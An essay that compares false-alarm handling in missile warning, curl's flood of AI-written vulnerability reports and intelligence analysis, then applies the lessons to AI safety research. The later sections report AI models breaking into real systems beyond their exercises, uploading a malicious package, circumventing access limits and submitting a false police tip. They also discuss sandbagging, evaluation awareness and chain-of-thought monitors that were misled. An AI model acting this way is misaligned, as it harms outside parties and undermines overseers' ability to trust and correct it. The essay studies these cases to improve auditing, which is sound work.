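One of the four threat assessments followed a Soviet training exercise with real missiles. A falling rocket fragment caused another, and computer faults caused the other two.

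The United States uses a lower standard for missiles aimed at its forces in a particular region. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a 2011 military instruction on missile warning. The instruction requires warnings of an attack on the United States to be "unambiguous", but regional commanders had chosen to receive reports of short-range missiles as fast as possible and accept more false ones. Soldiers who take shelter because of a false report lose a few minutes, while a nuclear launch in response to one would be irreversible.

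### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a huge Soviet attack. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed its data into the live system at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the signs were just what officers would expect from an all-out attack. The attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, but all the screens showed the same false data.

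Accounts of the episode have become more alarming as the government has released more documents. A posting by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that eight minutes later NORAD concluded an attack was under way.

The next serious alarm came at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

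Within minutes the officers decided that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the reported launches followed no sensible pattern, and the numbers differed between command posts. Even so, a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The cause was a faulty chip, which cost 46 cents according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

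In both years, the errors arose in computers that handled the sensors' data, so the two-sensor rule could help only if somebody checked the data straight from the sensors. Engineers later changed the format of the test messages and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending. They also built a separate site for testing software, which GAO expected to prevent a repeat of 1979. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

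*False Missile Alert* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains that engineers first responded to the 3 June error by changing a computer program to recognise it. When a similar error occurred three days later, the new program did not immediately identify it.

During these months, an assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a 3 a.m. call to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to call the president when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely, because the assistant is on record as listening to that night's conference.

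Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater largely agreed, but noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had dismissed the data, and wondered how the crews would have handled a real attack that began with stray signals. The political scientist Scott Sagan was more critical, arguing that the outcome might have been worse if the false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also argued that officials blamed cheap chips for faults in the design of the whole system.

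The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. A satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking such warnings, decided they were false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

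The likely cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the American missile base and the sun were almost exactly in line, so the reflection could have gone straight into the sensor. If so, the five reports had a single cause and together were little stronger evidence than one. The following year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same bases from a very different angle, where the same reflection could not reach it.

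Petrov made a good decision, although the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. Several higher command posts would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans seem to have required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before a launch. The count of five missiles, on which he based his argument, was strong evidence against an all-out attack, but it would have been no help if the United States had begun with a small one.

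### AI-written reports at curl

Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions use its code. Outsiders send its small team reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has described how AI changed those reports in posts including *The pressure*.

The project began paying rewards for real vulnerabilities in 2019. Of the first 415 reports, 64 (about 15 per cent) described a real vulnerability, and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. Bad reports were usually easy to recognise. But on 28 December 2023, somebody reported a serious memory flaw in good English, with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times and could not find the flaw. He asked exactly where it was, received a series of invented answers and closed the report that afternoon. He wrote that convincing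 bad reports were worse than obvious ones.

By 2025 the number of reports had more than doubled and fewer than 5 per cent were real, so the team had to read more than 20 reports for each vulnerability, up from about seven. Stenberg tried asking people to declare their use of AI, and he tried bans and public shaming, but none of this stopped the reports, according to LWN. He ended the rewards in January 2026. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because it would have deterred some people who had found real flaws.

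Two months later the reports improved sharply. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share that identified real vulnerabilities back at 15 to 16 per cent, although almost every report now involved AI. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Better models are the obvious explanation, but ending the rewards may also have driven away people interested only in money. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

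The volume of reports exhausted the curl team even after precision had returned to its old level. The team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. It stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July, as described in Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) and the posts published with it.

### What a working demonstration proves

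A maintainer who doubts a report can ask for a working demonstration, a short program or set of steps that triggers the flaw. The person who reported the invented memory flaw of 2023 could not say where it was. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, preparing a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a vulnerability, but with AI it now takes "just a prompt or two".

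In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new scanning service to find one of the worst curl flaws in years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on a computer that was sending it a file. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the problem. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks.

In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, with material for reproducing them. The team accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and one was backwards, because its suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about. The service's precision was therefore 91 per cent if any genuine problem counts, but only 11 per cent if the problem has to be a vulnerability. (Curl had also recently raised its own bar for what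 counts.)

A demonstration can prove that the code misbehaves without showing that the fault matters. Many of the new reports involve odd combinations of settings that no real user is likely to choose, and someone who knows the software has to judge whether an attacker could do harm with them.

A machine's check of its own findings is weaker evidence than a demonstration. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model analysed curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, after rechecking each one. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that several hours' work by the curl team cut the list to one, of low severity. Three of the five were behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

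Stenberg still thinks projects should use these tools. Similar tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year, and attackers can run them too. Curl responded to the workload by openly changing its rules. It now treats more of the trivial problems as ordinary bugs, and since late October it has handled all but the most serious reports in public. Anyone can help assess those reports, but attackers can also read about a flaw before the repair reaches users.

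Investigating alerts about possible break-ins is the security work that most resembles intelligence analysis. These alerts are harder to check than reports of flaws, because staff must reconstruct what an intruder did from incomplete traces. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 25 simulated incidents and 135 alerts, some of them false. The newest models, such as GPT-5, did much better than older ones but still had a lot of room for improvement. Companies have since replaced those models.

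### Which lessons transfer to intelligence

| | Breast screening | Missile warning | Software flaws | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon is the truth known? | Weeks for an alarm, about two years for a miss | Within about half an hour | Hours or days for a report, perhaps years for a miss | Often years, sometimes never |
| How cheap is a check? | Moderate: more images, perhaps a biopsy | Cheap, once a second sensor network exists | Cheap to reproduce, costlier to judge and repair | Often expensive, and may expose a source |
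| Does an opponent adapt? | No | Yes | Partly: attackers look for the same flaws | Yes |
| Who pays for false alarms? | The woman and the clinic | Crews at first, potentially everyone | Maintainers, often volunteers | The people flagged and the agency |

A trial like MASAI would be the most useful practice for intelligence agencies to copy, but they can seldom run one for the threats they fear most. MASAI's two groups had about 175 interval cancers between them, and the trial's margin of error was still wide. An agency that missed one major attack every five years would need almost 900 years to record as many misses.

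Agencies could run trials on more common tasks. Suppose an agency randomly divides 40,000 airfield images into two groups. Two analysts read every image in one group, and software decides which images in the other need a second analyst. If 2 per cent of the images show launchers, each group contains about 400, roughly as many as the cancers in each MASAI group. The agency would then need a better source, such as sharper images taken later, to establish which images in both groups showed launchers, including those that nobody flagged.

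If the group with software did as well, the agency could reasonably stop requiring two analysts on every image. It would have to repeat the trial, however, because an army that learned what the software looked for could cover or repaint its launchers, whereas tumours don't change shape to avoid detection. The trial would also justify the change only for reporting launchers, which is what it measured, and not for striking them.

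The two-sensor rule is a good model for irreversible decisions if the second source exists before the crisis and its data don't pass through the same computer as the first source's. It works especially well for missiles because silence from the second sensor is strong evidence against an attack. If radars would detect 95 per cent of real attacks, their silence divides the odds of an attack by about 20. In the airfield example, the agency would intercept an order for only half of real launcher sites, so the absence of an intercept only halves the odds. An analyst who dismissed every lead without a second source would therefore miss many real threats.

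Curl's experience supports asking for checkable evidence with each lead. Software that reports launchers could supply the image, the time, the coordinates and an earlier picture of the same place, so that an analyst could confirm within minutes that the vehicles had arrived. This would not show what the vehicles were for, just as reproducing a bug does not show that an attacker could use it. An agency should therefore record separately how often its software is right about what is there and how often the finding matters. A tool that is right about what is there 91 per cent of the time, but whose findings matter 11 per cent of the time, may be excellent for updating a map but poor for deciding when to alert a commander.

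Who bears the burden of false alarms is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to intelligence. A woman who attends screening risks a false alarm but may also have her own cancer caught early. The regional commanders who accepted more false missile warnings were protecting their own troops, and curl's maintainers could change the rules when the work became too much. But a traveller wrongly placed on a watchlist had no say in the threshold and may never learn why border officials keep stopping them. An agency that sets its threshold by its own workload will not account for that harm.

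## Machine-generated findings in AI safety research

AI safety researchers study whether AI models will cause harm that nobody asked for. Their work is probably closer to intelligence analysis than breast screening or software maintenance is, because the behaviour they look for is rare, its causes are hard to see, and a model may act differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models had written and done) for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. It found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million.

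Similar behaviour was common in a different pool. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If those runs were a fair sample, the true rate for that exercise is probably between 11 and 35 per cent. Neither this rate nor the one from the 481 million transcripts is the general rate at which Claude misbehaves. Most of those transcripts presumably came from tasks that gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, whereas every AISI run gave it one.

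It is harder to establish why a model did something than what it did. Transcripts usually include a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this can omit or misstate what influenced the action. Researchers can also study a model's training. Anthropic did this to learn why Mythos 5 had explained away evidence during one of the four incidents, and found no single root cause.

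Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Similarly, an army that knows when a satellite will pass overhead can hide its launchers, so the photographs will be accurate but misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### How AI systems search, audit and grade

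In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from hacking exercises in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. This first search found three incidents. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discovered a set that contained a fourth. The first search had missed this incident because those transcripts were never on the list to be searched, not because anyone had read and misjudged them.

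Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage, because a person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

An audit produces new transcripts instead of searching old ones. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three models:

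1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore, such as an office assistant that comes across evidence of fraud.
2. An auditor model plays the people and computer systems in that situation and talks to the target model over many turns. It can go back and try a different approach.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on criteria such as deception.
4. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

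Anthropic had used much the same arrangement in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, which documents the seed instructions, separate prompts for the auditor and the judge, and summaries written by the judge.

A high score from the judge is only a lead, because the judge may have misread the transcript or the auditor may have pushed the target into behaviour that would never arise in ordinary use. A low score can also mislead if the auditor never created the situation in which the target would misbehave.

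### How well the auditors and graders do

Researchers need a model with a known flaw to measure how often an audit succeeds. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors identified the flaw.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an AI agent, which identified the flaw in 13 per cent of its investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the rate to 42 per cent. AI did better on narrower tasks. A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that somebody had already described, and these distinguished altered models from ordinary ones 88 per cent of the time. A third agent explored models without knowing what to look for and found 7 of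 10 planted behaviours. Current models would presumably score higher, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

AI graders often agree with people on everyday questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and human judges agreed on the better of two chatbot answers 85 per cent of the time, excluding ties, while human judges agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time.

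Agreement with careful human readers is a poor measure of a grader when misconduct is rare, because a grader that never reports misconduct will still agree with them almost every time. Researchers need to measure separately how many real cases a grader catches and how many harmless transcripts it flags.

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. The filters against hacking in one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two. Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's written statements that its surroundings were simulated. CIA analysts made a similar mistake when they judged Curveball mainly by his own story. Three incidents are also a very small sample, and catching them doesn't show how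 often a monitor raises false alarms, since one that blocked everything would catch all three.

### The comparison with talking apes

The best-known criticism of how researchers interpret such findings comes from staff at the British government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines claims that AI models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

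Attempts to teach apes sign language began with striking stories. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers took this as a new phrase, but they had not counted how often apes combined signs in ways that made no sense. The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

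Summerfield and colleagues saw the same reliance on anecdote in a famous story about GPT-4. The model reportedly hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to the worker about being blind. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using the hiring website and did the browsing for the model.

They also objected to missing controls. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. That result would be just as likely if the models were only following instructions, so its likelihood ratio for scheming is close to 1. A study of cheating at chess had firmer evidence, because OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and these may just have been bad moves.

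Sometimes a result is alarming mainly because of the story around it. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut down will sometimes keep working, and readers may conclude that it resists being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues suggested giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers as often, the first result mostly reflects how the model handles contradictory instructions. Early results from Petri give a similar reason for caution, since some models tried to report a company's "wrongdoing" to outsiders even when the secret was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

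Finally, they criticised language that implies models have beliefs and intentions. By their count, one paper used forms of the word "pretending" 137 times. They compared a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously, and did not argue that scheming is impossible.

### Answers to the criticism

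Some researchers claimed less than their critics feared. The paper on a model that traded on inside information and then hid having done so described its single example as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen. One verified case is enough to show that the behavior can occur. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that such caveats were admirable, but pointed out that later papers and news reports tend to drop them.

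Others defend constructed scenarios as a way to find weaknesses early. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an experiment in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. When the Bureau questioned what such scenarios can prove, the lead researcher answered that they still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog makes a related case for studying individual transcripts, on the grounds that researchers know what to measure once they have seen a model alter records or hide a change to code. Both arguments are reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but neither establishes how often the behavior occurs.

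The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence against the claim that models misbehave only in fictional scenarios, because nobody had designed the situation to tempt the model into attacking outsiders. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that its hacking exercises had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

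The same incidents give little support to the stronger claim about scheming. Anthropic found that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise or tried to hide evidence of their actions. It described the problem, which is still serious, as recklessness combined with biased reasoning.

In July, Anthropic had first given a more reassuring explanation, calling the incidents closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September it acknowledged that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

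The revised view rested partly on resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding transcript, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This kind of control, which the ape researchers lacked, distinguishes a model that could not tell the systems were real from one that explained the evidence away.

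Resampling also showed that a single transcript can mislead. In one transcript, an unreleased research model broke into outside systems, realised that they were real and stopped at once. When researchers reran the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript might conclude that the model was fairly safe.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

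On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a further set of cases, from evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
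- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic presented these as examples and called the real-world impact minimal. Some involved websites of US government agencies.

In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

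The evidence that this happened is about as good as such evidence gets. Anthropic had the transcript, and after it notified the police, they found a matching tip in the website's records, which an error in Anthropic's records could not have put there. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

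The cause is less certain. Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because the model doesn't seem to have met an obstacle. A simpler explanation is that it treated the form as an exercise and filled it with plausible text. The police would have had a false lead to investigate either way.

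All these cases took a long time to come to light.

| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | About three months |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July 2026 | Police learned of it on 7 October 2026 | 81 days |

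Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar says that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Until then, nobody had made a thorough search, so the lack of known break-ins was weak evidence that there had been none. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

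### Showing that a danger is absent

Researchers can establish that a model sent a false tip with one authentic transcript, ideally supported by a matching record elsewhere, regardless of how many other transcripts they searched or how poor the search was. But a claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies depends almost entirely on how much they searched and how well, because finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found the danger.

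Suppose researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a particular hidden tendency, and an audit finds nothing. The table assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. The first two rows use the success rates of the 2025 auditing agent.

| Chance that the audit would find the tendency | Probability of the tendency after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.4% |
| 42% | 3.0% |
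| 90% | 0.5% |

More audits help only if they can miss this tendency for different reasons. If a model with the tendency has an even chance of recognising every test and behaving well, no number of clean audits could bring the probability that a model has it below about 2.6 per cent.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts has a similar limit. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still do so about 6 per cent of the time. This result alone therefore cannot rule out that the search misses nearly half. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a much better estimate of the share it misses, if they resembled real ones.

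The scope of a finding also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that automated monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox, the sealed environment for tests. This finding covers recent evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, but the four break-ins happened in exercises built by an outside partner.

The August *Risk Report* argued more broadly that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. A model is misaligned when its behaviour or goals conflict with what its developers intend. One step in the argument was that hidden, severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was "very unlikely". Anthropic supported this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to train misaligned models, an examination of how it had trained its current models, and an alignment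 assessment.

Those four lines of evidence are probably not independent. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models presumably depend on how models behave when observed, so if models can recognise tests, both could be wrong for the same reason.

In METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

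In ICD 203's terms, this is a judgment of low likelihood made with limited confidence. A reader who quotes only the low likelihood will think that METR endorsed the report, and one who quotes only the limited confidence will think that METR found the models dangerous.

The review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning better than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

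An argument for safety based on limited capabilities holds whatever the model's tendencies, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophe is safe in that respect. But the argument weakens as models improve. In November METR published further results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

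Anthropic's experience shows that a clean audit result can mislead. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as the company later found in Mythos 5. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The earlier results may still have been accurate for every situation the audits covered.

Later tests did include that situation. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the figures to real systems. The 30 per cent figure could overstate the danger if the models would stop when real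 people were at risk, but Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated.

### When AI also does the research

AI now does some of the research whose conclusions people must judge. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin cited a figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described that and related items on Calvin's list as ordinary business. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as leading a task, and development work is broader than safety research.

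Estimates of the overall speed-up centre on twofold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below twofold, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and most of the METR staff on the assessment estimated a speed-up of about twofold on well-specified tasks.

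The public wording turned an uncertain estimate into a flat assertion. ICD 203 would have required an intelligence analyst to express that uncertainty.

The difference could affect what the company does. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold for early warning should need less evidence than one for declaring a danger, because waiting for proof would delay the warning. In the same way, a commander can move aircraft before anyone has confirmed the launchers.

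Faster research should help with many of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues identified. Terrace spent long hours replaying videos of one chimpanzee, whereas an AI agent can rerun an experiment 1,000 times, replace a threatening story with one about desserts as a control, and count every result rather than only the memorable ones. Much of the weak work on scheming seems to have lacked controls that would now take an afternoon to run.

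AI agents also make negative results easy to produce, and these are harder to check than positive findings, which a researcher can look for in the transcript. If an agent reports that it tested a model in 500 situations and found nothing, the model may be safe in those situations, or a coding error may have broken the test in all of them. The report can look the same either way. A positive control helps to tell the two cases apart. The agent would run the same test on a model with a planted flaw, and the researchers would discard the negative result if the test missed the flaw.

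The researcher, the grader and the subject may also be versions of the same model. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts of Claude's work, and the August *Risk Report* includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Such a review may well find real mistakes, but models tend to share errors, so its approval adds less than an outsider's would. An analyst would not normally ask a source to certify its own reliability. Having people check a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared would show how often it cleared one wrongly.

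People outside the companies can do little of this without the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about "verifying" what AI companies claim about the risk of losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an OpenAI incident, wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

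Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, but it was less open with evidence about the pace of its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Intelligence agencies ask for the same trust when they protect their sources. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which parts of the assessment they have to take on trust.
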